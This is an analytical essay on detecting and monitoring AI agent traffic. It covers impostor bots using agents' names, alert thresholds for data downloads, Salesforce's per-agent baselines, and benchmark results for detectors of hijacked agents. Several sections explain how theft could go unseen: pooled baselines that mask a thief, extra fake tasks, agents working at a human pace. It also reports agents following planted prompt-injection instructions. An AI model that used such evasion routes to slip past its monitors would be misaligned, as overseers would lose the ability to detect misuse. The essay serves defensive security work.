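At the marketplace, every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, a method called credential stuffing. Their visits under the agent's name were about one and a half times as many as Cequence counted that week from all genuine agents in five industries.

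A limit of 50,000 a day would not reliably separate the two attacks from the harmless agent, even though both attacks had higher daily counts. Cequence counted requests in one case, visits in another and login attempts in the third, and an attacker can send less. Cequence also found bots that used agents' names while searching for passwords and other secrets. Infosecurity Magazine reports that these bots peaked at around 1,450 visits a day across the businesses Cequence protects, a small fraction of what the harmless agent sent to a single carrier.

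The carrier and the marketplace both received traffic that claimed a false identity. The harmless agent presented itself as a desktop browser, and the attackers presented themselves as an agent. A site that admitted known agents and blocked undeclared automation would have wrongly blocked the harmless agent and admitted the attackers.

### What the sessions revealed

A browser update showed that the carrier's agent traffic was automated. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but its share of the agent's traffic rose from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours. Thousands of separate people were unlikely to update that closely together, so the traffic probably came from browsers that one operator ran in the cloud.

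This reverses earlier advice from the security company Imperva, which said in 2025 in SC Media's *Malicious bots now make up more than a third of web traffic* that bots often use outdated browsers and people usually have the latest one. At the carrier, blocking outdated browsers would have stopped customers who had not updated yet and let the agent through.

The update showed only that the traffic had one operator. The multi-factor authentication is better evidence that the traffic was harmless, because a thief with only a password would normally fail it. Looking at bills and adding phones to a cart is weaker evidence, since someone who had taken over an account might do the same.

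The marketplace's attackers could be identified because they visited only the sign-in page and never signed in. Repeated failures are weaker evidence of an attack when attempts aren't independent, and they rarely are. If a genuine visitor's attempts each failed independently one time in ten, ten attempts would all fail once in 10 billion times, but an agent with an outdated saved password fails every time and may keep trying. The number of usernames is a better way to tell this agent from the attackers, because it would try one account and they would try thousands.

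A single visit may contain only one failed login, so a site has to group visits before a pattern of failed logins appears. The attackers in the marketplace's case made this easy by using the same agent name throughout. Visits from attackers who changed names and network addresses would be harder to group.

At the consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million login attempts, of which about 82% (about 2.9 million) scored too low to set off conventional bot detection. The percentage covers only attempts that Cequence's own analysis had judged unauthorised, so it does not measure how many attacks the analysis missed or how many customers Cequence blocked by mistake. Help Net Security does not say which behaviour Cequence used to identify the attempts.

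Conventional bot detection relies heavily on signals from the visitor's browser, which attackers can suppress or imitate. Requests sent directly to a site's API may never run the code that collects these signals. Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) reports that 65.3% of the popular websites DataDome tested failed to detect any of ten simulated bots. DataDome sells bot protection, but its result suggests that the brand's difficulty is common.

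Cequence advises sites to save extra checks and rate limits for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. An agent could then compare prices without interruption, while an attacker would face those checks and limits where he could do harm. The marketplace case shows a gap in this approach, because credential stuffing happens at the sign-in page, before any payment, so a site would still need a rule for repeated failed logins.

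### From reading pages to signing in

TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* describes an old security assumption that good bots "only read, never write", meaning they never submit forms or change anything. A site could therefore block all bots from doing either without losing much. But an agent has to submit forms to book a hotel, so a site that wants its business must allow the same actions that an impostor needs.

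Among the established agents Cequence followed, the share of visits that involved signing in, booking, buying, paying or managing an account rose from 1.4% in May 2026 to 13% in November. Much of that rise came from a 73% fall in read-only visits. Visits that involved such actions grew by 240%, which would have raised their share to only about 4.6% if read-only visits had stayed level.

Individual agents also differed. Meta's Muse agent took such actions on 51% of its visits in its first 30 days. DataDome found that monthly traffic from AI bots to login pages on its network grew more than eightfold in the first half of 2026. A site's record of agent behaviour from May would therefore have been a poor baseline for November, even if total visits had stayed the same.

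### Attackers who borrow an agent's name

Nearly every program that visits a website sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot, but the sender can write anything in it. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* examined one day of traffic on the company's network and found about 6.3 million requests that looked for private files and had user-agent strings falsely naming AI bots. Many of these files hold passwords and access keys.

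Most of the requests belonged to one campaign. About 1,600 network addresses sent 94% of them, and most of those addresses switched among a dozen AI bot names. The campaign reached more than 100,000 sites, so the average site received fewer than 60 of its requests that day. For comparison, an employee in the opening example sent 37 backend requests while looking into one sales question. A site could hardly set a volume threshold low enough to catch 60 requests without also flagging ordinary visitors. Fastly could detect the campaign because it saw traffic to all the sites, but a single site could still have recognised the requests for password files, which ordinary visitors don't make.

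Fastly identified the impostors by checking whether each network address belonged to the company named in the user-agent string. AI companies publish their addresses for this purpose. Some also sign their requests cryptographically, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026). Most AI bot traffic on Fastly's network passed the address check.

Such checks expose programs that falsely claim to be agents, but they don't apply when a program claims to be an ordinary browser, as the carrier's harmless agent did. A verified name also shows only whose software is visiting, not who is using it, so a thief could still give a genuine agent a stolen password and ask it to sign in.

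Vendors report widely different shares of impostors. Cequence found that 63% of visits claiming to come from Perplexity's agents were probing for secrets. DataDome found that nearly 2.4% of requests under the name of PerplexityBot, Perplexity's search crawler, were fraudulent, according to TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind*. Cequence counted visits and DataDome counted requests, and the two companies protect different websites. A single campaign like the one Fastly found could also raise the share sharply while it lasted. Neither figure shows misconduct by Perplexity, since the impostors only used its name.

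### Daily rhythms in agent traffic

The time of day can help show whether people are behind automated traffic. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, compared AI bots on the network of Akamai, which delivers and protects websites. He distinguished crawlers from fetchers, which retrieve a page when a user asks an assistant something. He expected fetchers to slow down at night, when users sleep, and crawlers to continue.

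ChatGPT's and Perplexity's fetchers mostly followed this pattern. ChatGPT's traffic fell at night in each region, though usually not in Asia-Pacific. The crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity had no daily rhythm.

Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, was an exception, because its traffic showed no daily rhythm either. Lester took this as a sign that users drive less of its activity. The flat pattern does not prove this, since people can also schedule tasks for the night or leave an agent working while they sleep.

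The daily rhythm of requests may be more useful for estimating how much of a mixed stream runs around the clock. Suppose a fetcher sends a site 10,000 requests in its busiest hour and 2,000 in its quietest, and an impostor using the same name adds a steady 5,000 an hour. The totals become 15,000 and 7,000, and the ratio of the busiest hour to the quietest falls from 5 to about 2. The site can conclude that at most 7,000 requests an hour come from a constant source, but it can't identify which ones. It would also see a normal rhythm if the impostor worked only during the day.

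Rules designed to catch malicious bots seem to separate AI fetchers from AI crawlers less well than hourly traffic does. Fetchers act on a user's request, while crawlers collect pages in bulk, and Akamai could see this difference in the hourly traffic of most of the bots it compared. According to the security company Thales, rules for malicious bots flagged more than 10% of fetcher sessions and nearly 9% of crawler sessions. These sessions include some that site owners had chosen to block, so the percentages are not false alarm rates.

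## A data-access alert set for staff and applied to agents

A company that deploys its own agents can find out which users are agents, whereas consumer websites often have to guess. But the alerts that protect the company's data may still depend on how much an employee normally reads. Obsidian Security, which sells protection for business software used online (SaaS), claims that agents move 16 times more data than human users. An agent that moved that much would set off many alerts designed for people, so it matters how Obsidian arrived at the number.

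### Obsidian's 16-fold claim

Zhu (2025) made the claim in *AI Agents Are Rewriting SaaS Security. Are You Ready?*, a post that also launched Obsidian's product for monitoring agents. Zhu attributes it to work with customers but gives no sample size, period, unit or method. In a press release for the same launch, Obsidian's chief executive, Hasan Imam, compared agents with "humans accessing SaaS applications" and also gave no method.

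Later versions changed the comparison. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Data Security* (2026) compares agents with one human user "over the same window". The company's product page *AI Agent Security* compares AI with "any human workflow". These are different measurements, because one person can carry out many workflows in a day, yet the figure is 16 in each.

Zhu's one example is an agent from Glean, a workplace search company, that downloaded over 16 million files while all other users and apps combined downloaded one million. That ratio is also 16 to 1, so the 16-fold claim may come from this case, though Obsidian does not say so. Obsidian Security's *AI agents are silently changing how data leaves your apps* attributes the figure to the company's whole customer network. The article's Glean example compares 8 million files with fewer than half a million, again a ratio of at least 16 to 1.

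The Glean example compares one agent with all other users combined, so it can't support a claim about the average user. If there were 1,000 other accounts, the agent would have downloaded 16,000 times as many files as the average account. Search software also has to read a company's documents to build an index, so many of the downloads may not have been for particular tasks.

### Alerts that vendors document

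Splunk's *Spike in exported records from Salesforce cloud* contains a complete alert rule. Splunk makes software for searching logs, and Salesforce stores companies' customer and sales records. The rule selects requests that programs made to Salesforce and adds up the rows they processed for each user and day. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each user's earlier daily totals. It flags the latest total if the user has at least seven daily totals and the latest is more than two standard deviations from the mean.

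Splunk warns that a setting of 2 or 3 standard deviations produces a lot of noise, and suggests 6 or 10 for alerts that go directly to analysts. If daily totals followed a normal distribution, a total more than 6 standard deviations above the mean would occur about once in a billion days. Splunk's advice suggests that very large downloads are far more common than the normal distribution predicts.

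The rule could also miss a new agent. An employee who has only used Salesforce in a browser may have no daily totals for program requests. If she connects an agent, the rule raises no alert until it has seven totals, and by then the agent's activity has become her baseline.

Other vendors set a fixed number. Palo Alto Networks' *Predefined Policies to Detect Suspicious User Activity* includes an alert for downloads of more than 20 different files or folders in an hour, a number customers can't edit themselves. A Microsoft template for Defender for Cloud Apps raises an alert at more than 50 downloads in a minute. An older Microsoft training page, *Create threat protection policies in Defender for Cloud Apps*, gives the default as more than 10 downloads in five minutes.

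| Fixed alert | Equivalent hourly rate | Agent downloading a steady 240 files an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks: over 20 files in an hour | 20 | Alert after about five minutes |
| Microsoft, older default: over 10 downloads in five minutes | 120 | Alert within three minutes |
| Microsoft, template: over 50 downloads in a minute | 3,000 | No alert |

The employee in the earlier invoice example, who opened 25 invoices in 50 minutes, would also set off the Palo Alto Networks alert if each invoice counted as a download. The agent in that example read 87 invoices a minute on average, enough to set off all three alerts.

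Some alerts compare a program with a person. Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* lists one for a connected app whose file downloads are unusual "for the user". Salesforce's *ApiAnomalyEvent* describes a score from 0 to 1 for how far a user's requests depart from their habits. Its example is someone who usually downloads 10 accounts and then downloads 1,000. In a sample alert, the number of rows contributed 95% of the anomaly, while the network, browser, time of day and screen size contributed little. An agent running on a cloud server could differ from its user on all of these.

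Microsoft's guidance allows for some automated activity. *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* lists file synchronisation as a known cause of false download alerts. The mass-download alert described in *Common Defender for Cloud Apps threat protection policies* ignores activity from IP addresses in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to exclude devices working without a person. It would therefore also ignore downloads by an agent hosted on Azure, or by a thief who rented a server there.

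### What hospital logs show about people

Records of how many files people normally read in an hour would show whether 20 is a sensible limit. Hospitals are a promising source, because US law requires them to log who opened a patient's record, when, and what that person did.

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) reports that the University of Michigan's health system logged over 4 million accesses in one week. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports about 1.8 million accesses per workday at Vanderbilt University's medical centre, of which more than 30,000 raised alerts. These totals cover whole institutions, so they can't show how many records one employee opens in an hour.

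The unit of counting is also a problem in hospital logs. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* includes a sample log in which one worker generates six entries in eight minutes on a single patient's record, and *Use of My Health Record by Clinicians in the Emergency Department* describes an Australian system that logs several requests for one click. A 2020 review by Rule and colleagues, cited in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), found that many studies of these logs lack standardised measures. A company therefore has to measure how much log activity its own staff generate before it can set a sensible threshold.

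### A company with 950 employees and 50 agents

The numbers in this example are invented. Each of 950 employees reads an average of 20 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 10. Each of 50 agents, working under its own account, reads an average of 240, with a standard deviation of 120. The alert goes off at four standard deviations above the mean, and hourly counts are normally distributed unless stated otherwise. The last two columns show how many records above its average an account can read before reaching the threshold.

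| Way of setting the alert | Threshold, records an hour | False alerts an hour | Room on a staff account | Room on an agent account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff threshold for every account | 60 | 47 | 40 | None |
| One baseline for all accounts | 254 | 23 | 234 | 14 |
| Separate thresholds | 60 for staff, 720 for agents | 0.03 | 40 | 480 |
| Staff threshold, and average per task for agents | 60 for staff, 312 for an agent with 20 tasks | 0.03 | 40 | 72 |

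The staff threshold is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 records an hour. An agent's average is 1.5 of its own standard deviations above that, so the agent exceeds the threshold in 93% of normal hours. The 50 agents produce about 47 false alerts an hour, while the 950 employees together produce about one every 33 hours.

Suppose, as in the earlier base-rate example, that an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 account-hours and the alert catches 90% of those hours. The 1,000 accounts then produce 0.009 real alerts an hour, or one every four or five days. About 1 alert in 5,200 is real, compared with about 1 in 5 (22%) when the company monitored staff alone.

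Skewed data could produce many false alerts even without agents. A lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, often fits counts of this kind better than the normal distribution. If staff counts were lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation, 0.5% of staff hours would exceed 60 records. Staff alone would produce about five false alerts an hour, and only about 1 in 580 staff alerts would be real. To restore the original false alarm rate, the company would have to raise the staff threshold to about 118, which would more than double the number of records an employee could steal on top of normal use without triggering an alert.

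### What the false alerts cost

An analyst who follows Splunk's instructions has to note the user's role and the number of records, identify the system that downloaded them if possible, and then ask the user and a manager whether the download was authorised. If this takes ten minutes, 47 alerts an hour would keep nearly eight analysts busy. They would spend about 870 hours finding each real alert.

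Most security teams can't spend that much time, so they leave some alerts unread. Yan and colleagues estimate an auditor's chance of examining an attack's alert as the share of alerts of that type the auditor inspects. One analyst checking six alerts an hour in random order would inspect 13% of the 47. The alert still catches 90% of attack hours, but the analyst would examine alerts from only about 12% of all attack hours.

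Yan and colleagues propose dividing alerts by type, ranking the types by priority, and giving each a budget. Here, the analyst could check alerts from staff accounts first. There are few enough to check them all, so attacks on staff accounts would no longer be hidden among the agents' alerts. Attacks on agent accounts would remain hard to find. They also assume that attackers know the order of priority and choose their targets accordingly, so a company that never checked agent alerts would encourage attackers to use agent accounts.

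Another way to save time is to raise a single alert for continuing behaviour, as Microsoft does for repeated failed log-ins. With 50 agents, there would then be at most 50 open alerts, but if a thief started copying data through an agent that already had an open alert, no new one would appear.

Administrators can also exclude the agents, which Microsoft's anomaly policies allow for any user, but this ends the monitoring along with the false alerts. Defender also automatically disables a policy that matches more than 50,000 times a day on three of the last seven days, according to Microsoft's training page. If each alert counts as one match, about 2,200 agents working around the clock would generate enough alerts under the staff threshold to exceed that daily limit. Microsoft may also retire a noisy alert, as with the two Sentinel detections. Microsoft's *Cloud Discovery anomaly detection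 policy* announced one such retirement by July 2024.

Agents also make the logs longer. In an eight-hour day, the 950 employees read 152,000 records. The 50 agents read 288,000 if they work around the clock, so the company would log nearly three times as many reads as before, though the number of log entries may grow by more or less than that. The company has to store these entries, and an analyst has to search them when investigating an alert.

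### How agents hide a theft from a staff account

A company might try to reduce the false alerts by calculating one baseline from all 1,000 accounts. The pooled mean is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 240 = 31. The pooled variance includes the variation within each group and the distance of each group from the pooled mean:

σ² = 0.95 × (10² + (20 − 31)²) + 0.05 × (120² + (240 − 31)²) = 3,114

The standard deviation is 55.8 and the threshold is 31 + 4 × 55.8 = 254. Agents make up 5% of the accounts but contribute 93% of the variance, so they largely determine the threshold for everyone.

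A thief using a stolen staff account could now read 250 records an hour without triggering an alert, more than 12 times what an employee normally reads. The agents' heavy activity has raised the baseline enough to hide unusual activity by someone else, an effect called masking. In an eight-hour day, the thief could take 2,000 records, compared with 480 under the staff threshold.

With the pooled baseline, the company still gets about 23 false alerts an hour, because an agent exceeds the 254-record threshold in 45% of normal hours. Masking also grows as the company adds agents. If agents held 10% of the accounts, the pooled threshold would rise to about 349 records without anyone changing the rule.

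Masking can also happen on a single account over time. LogRhythm, whose software scores each user's activity against a baseline, warns that anomalous activity on one day becomes part of the next day's baseline. After an agent runs a large one-off job, heavy reading looks less unusual for the next few days. Axelsson warned that a patient thief could exploit this.

### The room left by a separate threshold

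With separate thresholds, the one for staff stays at 60 records and the one for agents is 240 + 4 × 120 = 720. False alerts fall back to about 0.03 an hour. An agent's average is now 480 records below its threshold, compared with 40 for an employee, because the agent's standard deviation is 12 times as large.

A thief who took all 480 records every hour would set off the alert in about half of the hours, because the agent's own reading varies. A thief who took 120 an hour, which is one standard deviation, would set it off in only 0.13% of hours. Through a staff account, a thief could take only 10 records an hour with the same chance of an alert. Over a full day, the thief would get 2,880 records through an agent working around the clock and 80 through an employee working eight hours.

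Skyhigh Security's *About Anomalies* says administrators may want to adjust thresholds by hand to control how many new anomalies the system generates. In this example, raising the agents' threshold from 60 to 720 removes nearly all their false alerts, but it also means a thief can take more data before anyone notices. Anyone who measured only alert volume would see just the improvement. The same trade-off applies to systems that learn a baseline for each agent, wherever an agent's workload varies widely.

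### Testing the average per task

Much of an agent's variation comes from how many tasks it receives. Suppose an agent does 20 tasks in an hour and reads an average of 12 records for each, with a standard deviation of 4. If the tasks are independent, their average varies much less than any single task. For n tasks with mean m and standard deviation s, the threshold for the average is

T = m + ks / √n

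With k = 4, this gives a limit of 12 + 16 / √20 = 15.6 records per task, or 312 for an hour of 20 tasks. An agent could then access about 72 extra records (ks√n) in that hour without triggering the alert, compared with 480 under the hourly threshold. At 80 tasks an hour, it could access about 143 extra records.

The improvement is so large because the number of tasks explains almost all the variation in the hourly count, and dividing by the number of tasks removes that variation. If every hour had exactly 20 tasks, the standard deviation of the hourly count would be only 18. For it to reach 120, the number of tasks would have to vary around 20 with a standard deviation of about 10.

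The formula fails when tasks share a cause. If someone renames a set of database tables, all 20 tasks in the next hour may need extra reads. If ρ is the correlation between any two tasks in the same hour, the standard deviation of their average becomes

(s / √n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even at ρ = 0.1, this is 1.7 times as large. If the company kept the threshold at 15.6, the false alarm rate would rise about 300-fold, to 0.9% of hours, or roughly one false alert every two hours across the 50 agents. Raising the threshold to restore the original rate would increase the room from 72 records to 122.

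Skewed task sizes have a similar effect. Suppose 98% of tasks read 10 records and the other 2% read 110. The mean is still 12, but the standard deviation is 14, so the room above the mean for 20 tasks grows to 250 records and the hourly threshold is 490. Three long tasks in the same hour exceed that threshold, which happens in 0.7% of hours instead of the expected 0.003%. As with the agents' search counts, a few long runs make the mean and standard deviation a poor basis for a threshold.

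A thief can also avoid the per-task test by starting more tasks. Twenty extra tasks of 12 records each would take 240 records and leave the average per task unchanged. The company could also limit the number of tasks, but a threshold at four standard deviations would allow about 40 extra tasks, or 475 records. That is almost the same number of extra records as the hourly threshold allows, so the per-task test helps only if a thief can't easily create tasks that look genuine.

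Fabbri and LeFevre's work on hospital records suggests one way to check this. Their system looks for a link in the hospital's database between the patient and the employee who opened the record. For example, if the appointments table has a row with the same patient and doctor, the system explains the access as "Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave." It can also follow longer links, such as an appointment with another doctor in the same department. In tests on more than 4.5 million accesses, it explained over 94%.

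A company could similarly require a customer's support ticket or an employee's question for each agent task, then check whether the records the agent read relate to it. This would be harder than in a hospital because agents read records they don't need. The agent in the invoice example read all 400 invoices to find 25 from one supplier, so a strict check would leave 94% of them unexplained. A looser rule that accepted any invoice in the folder would explain them all, but a thief could then read the whole folder without being flagged. Even at the hospital, up to about 270,000 accesses could remain, too many to examine by hand.

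### Agents on employees' accounts

Separate thresholds and per-task tests require the company to know which activity came from an agent, which is hard when the agent shares an employee's account.

If an employee in the example runs an agent under her own account all day, the account accesses an average of 260 records an hour. The staff threshold of 60 then sets off an alert in 95% of hours. If the system learns a new baseline instead, the threshold rises to about 742. A thief with her password could then take about 482 extra records in an average hour without setting off an alert, compared with 40 before she used the agent.

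Occasional agent use can cause both false alerts and missed theft. If the agent works for one hour in ten, the account's mean is 44 records an hour and its standard deviation is 82, so the threshold is 372. The agent still sets off false alerts in about 18% of the hours when it works. In the other hours, the employee reads about 20 records an hour, and a thief could read roughly 350 more without setting off an alert.

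Some agents run on the credentials of the employee who built them, even when someone else is using them. Obsidian calls this "maker mode". Suppose a personnel manager builds an agent and 30 colleagues each ask it a question that requires 12 records. The log records all 360 reads under the manager's account, and an analyst who follows Splunk's instructions would ask her about downloads she knows nothing about. Her colleagues' accounts show none of these reads, so an alert on their activity would miss a colleague who used the agent to see personnel files he had no right to open.

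The agent's activity can also be hard to find in the log. Microsoft notes that its records show some apps' actions as the user's, and that Defender automatically leaves these actions out when an analyst looks up the app's activity. The analyst may therefore see little activity from an app that has read thousands of files.

An agent on an employee's account may also work at an ordinary human pace. SecurityBrief Asia describes simulations by the security company DTEX in which an agent worked through an employee's open session. In one, it took 24 minutes to find at-risk sales in Salesforce, summarise them and paste the data into an e-mail draft. In another, it took 10 minutes to collect local files into an archive and transfer it. DTEX found that this activity looked similar to legitimate work by the user. If such a task needs fewer than 60 records, even the strict staff threshold would raise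 no alert, whether the employee or a thief had instructed the agent.

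## Monitoring that gives each agent its own baseline

A company that can tell its agents from its staff can keep a baseline for each agent and compare the agent with its own past behavior. Salesforce does this for Agentforce, which its customers use to build agents that work with their business data. Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, security data scientists at Salesforce, described the system in March 2026 at [un]prompted, a conference on AI security.

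### How Salesforce scores a session

*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a summary based on the talk's transcript, reports that Agentforce handles about 1.8 million prompts a day across 55,000 customer organisations. More than 12,000 agents are active on a given day. Customers build these agents for their own purposes, so Salesforce can't write one rule for what they should all do. It also can't inspect the prompts, which are customer data, so the detector uses records of what the agents did.

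For each session, the detector counts the database calls and calculates the share of the available data that the agent read. It also checks whether the agent touched fields that agents rarely use or that carry a personal-data flag. It then measures how many standard deviations the session is from normal for the user, the agent and the organisation. Salesforce updates these baselines every night.

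The summary describes the scoring as distance-based but gives no formula. A simple version would combine the three deviations like this:

D = √(z_u² + z_a² + z_o²)

Here z_u, z_a and z_o are the session's deviations from the user's, agent's and organisation's averages, in standard deviations. The numbers in the table are invented, and the alert threshold is D = 5.

| Session | z_u | z_a | z_o | D | Alert |
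|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee uses a busy reporting agent for the first time in months | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | No |
| A thief copies a customer list through a support agent | 4.5 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 | Yes |
| An employee runs the annual audit through an agent | 4.5 | 5 | 3 | 7.4 | Yes |
| A thief looks up one customer's bank details | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | No |

A monitor that used only the user's baseline, with a threshold of four standard deviations, would flag the first session. The combined score doesn't flag it, because the request was normal for the agent. But the audit still causes a false alert, and the last theft goes unnoticed.

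*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a companion page to the summary, calls a deviation at all three levels "statistically near-impossible by chance". That would be roughly true if the levels were independent, but the same database reads count towards all three, so a large but harmless job can raise them together. Each level would exceed two standard deviations in 2.3% of sessions. All three would do so in about 1 session in 85,000 if they were independent, and in 1 session in 44 if they always moved together.

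The Salesforce team also tried scoring the complexity of each query, expecting thieves to write complicated ones. But the score reflected how customers had designed their agents, since the agents write the queries. Counts of calls and sensitive fields worked better. The team also kept the algorithm simple so a language model could explain each alert to an investigator.

The detector produces its results 12 to 24 hours after a session, so a thief could finish copying data long before an alert appears. Salesforce plans to score sessions while they run and to stop extreme ones automatically, but only after the detector passes a test against simulated attacks.

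### Fewer than 30 alerts a day

Salesforce's detector raises fewer than 30 alerts a day that need investigation. The summary calls this a signal-to-noise ratio of about 60,000 to 1, but that is only the ratio of prompts to alerts. It doesn't show how many alerts were real or how many attacks the detector missed.

Measuring alerts per agent per day also makes them look rarer than they are. Thirty alerts a day among 12,000 active agents is a rate of 0.25%, if each alert concerns a different agent. Even if every alert were false, the false alarm rate could not be much higher. But if attackers misused one agent a day and the detector caught 90% of these cases, only about 3% of the alerts would be real.

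Rittinghouse and Huang, whose colleagues were still labelling past alerts as correct or incorrect, reported no false alarm rate. They also advised tuning a detector until it produces the desired number of alerts. A low number of alerts may therefore reflect how many the analysts can handle more than how well the detector works.

### Agent identities at Microsoft and Google

Salesforce's early logs recorded what happened but not which user or agent caused it, so its analysts could not tell a busy employee from a compromised agent. Microsoft and Google address this by giving agents their own identities.

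Microsoft keeps a baseline for each agent that uses its Entra Agent ID service. It flags an agent that signs in more often than usual, uses unfamiliar resources, or tries to open something it has no permission for. It also flags an agent if its activity matches known attack patterns, if an administrator finds that someone has taken it over, or if it signs in on behalf of a user whose account already looks compromised. All six detections happen after the activity, not in real time.

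Of the six alerts, only the sign-in alert is based on an unusual volume of activity. An agent can sign in once and then read thousands of files, so this alert could miss the extra reading that sets off download alerts for staff. The alert for unfamiliar resources could raise false alarms, because an agent exploring a database for a new task will open tables it has never used.

Administrators can set Microsoft's system to block a risky agent automatically. Microsoft says in its guidance that "legitimate agents are unaffected", but that would require a false alarm rate of zero, and its risk report includes a button for marking false positives.

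Google gives each agent a cryptographic identity and attaches it to every action the agent takes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* (2026). Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a separate service with three layers. Fast statistical models first pick out unusual sessions, a slower analysis then assesses whether each is a threat, and a third layer examines individual tool calls. Unlike Salesforce's detector, the service needs the text of prompts and responses, so a company that cannot share or store that text cannot use it. Google and Microsoft give no false alarm rates either in the documents cited here.

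### Are agents more predictable than people?

The Salesforce speakers said, without giving figures, that baselines for agents produce substantially fewer false alarms than baselines for users, because an agent's logic is more constrained than a person's behaviour. Salesforce's customer guide *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* describes the accounts that connect Salesforce to other software as steadily active around the clock. But that software usually follows fixed instructions, so its regularity is weak evidence that agents are regular too.

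Google takes nearly the opposite view. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* says agents "behave non-deterministically", and Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, said an agent's access needs may change more dynamically than a person's. The security company Darktrace warns that agents follow their own methods and may act unexpectedly. All these companies sell agents or security products, and none of these statements is supported with measurements.

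Mendral's agent only investigates failed software builds, yet a session at the 95th percentile scanned about 2,800 times as many rows as the median session. A narrow job therefore doesn't guarantee a stable volume of data, though the agent's choice of tables and tools probably varies much less.

The objection about general-purpose agents has better support. Perplexity's Computer made no connector calls in most sessions and many in the rest, so its average number of calls isn't typical of either kind of session.

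A baseline for each type of task might work better for such an agent. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Machine Learning Week, 2026) describes a related method that Huang presented in another talk. She calculated more than 30 features of each agent's behaviour and used the k-means algorithm to group agents with similar values. An agent far from the centre of its group stands out. The same method could group sessions by task, but a session might be far from every group simply because its task is new.

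### Detectors tested on agent traces

Published experiments give the false alarm rates that the vendors leave out. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors on agents that had followed instructions planted by an attacker, for example in an e-mail the agent read. They trained most of the detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces covering e-mail, banking, web use, coding and medicine. The exception, AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set.

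The second column is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The last column assumes that attackers hijack 2% of sessions.

| What the detector uses | Ranking score | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as number of calls and length of results | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
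| Behaviour and how often each tool was called | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

A detector with a ranking score of 0.879 still produced about 12 false alerts for each real one. If 0.1% of sessions contained attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real, which is Axelsson's base-rate problem again. The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces and 38.7% of those chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks.

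These rates would be unworkable at Salesforce's scale. Even if an average Agentforce session contained 100 prompts, the detector that uses the order of tools would raise about 800 false alerts a day. Salesforce probably uses a much stricter threshold, which would also miss more attacks.

Another detector read all the text in each trace and reached a ranking score of 0.999 with no false alarms, but it had largely learned quirks of how the synthetic data were made. For example, "2026" appeared in 74.2% of ordinary harmless training traces but only 4.6% of attacked ones. When the researchers tested the trained detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, none did better than guessing.

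AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either set, scored 0.93 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless traces in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift. A false alarm rate from a benchmark could be far off, so a company would have to measure the rate on its own agents' traffic.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested how much information about an agent's usual tools improves detection. They hid a growing share of the tool names to simulate the agent using new tools.

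| Share of tool calls with familiar tools | Ranking score with tool counts | Ranking score without them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.879 | 0.830 |
| 48% | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| 0% | 0.787 | 0.830 |

The tool counts helped when the agent kept to familiar tools, made no difference when about half its calls used new ones, and made results worse when all of them did. This fits both the view that agents with a fixed job are easier to monitor and the warning about agents whose work keeps changing. The detector that used the order of tools got worse by the most, as its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. When the researchers randomly hid a fifth of the tool names during training, the rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

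Other studies report better results under easier conditions. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed 11 evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. *TrajAD* (2026), for example, used a balanced set of 60,000 traces. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks in a balanced test and 90% of its alerts are real. This means it also flags 10% of harmless samples. If 2% of samples were attacks, about 16% of its alerts would be real.

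An unusual trace also may not be an attack. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a set of 31,264 traces from agents running on six models, nearly 1 in 11 successful runs had an anomaly in how the agent reached its result. At that rate, a perfect anomaly detector would flag about 90 of every 1,000 successful runs even if there were no attacks. People also disagree about what counts as an anomaly. In a check of 140 traces, two human judgements matched on 118.

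### New agents, updates and sub-agents

A new agent has no history. Salesforce tells security teams to expect extra alerts for about the first 14 days. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has established how long this period should be.

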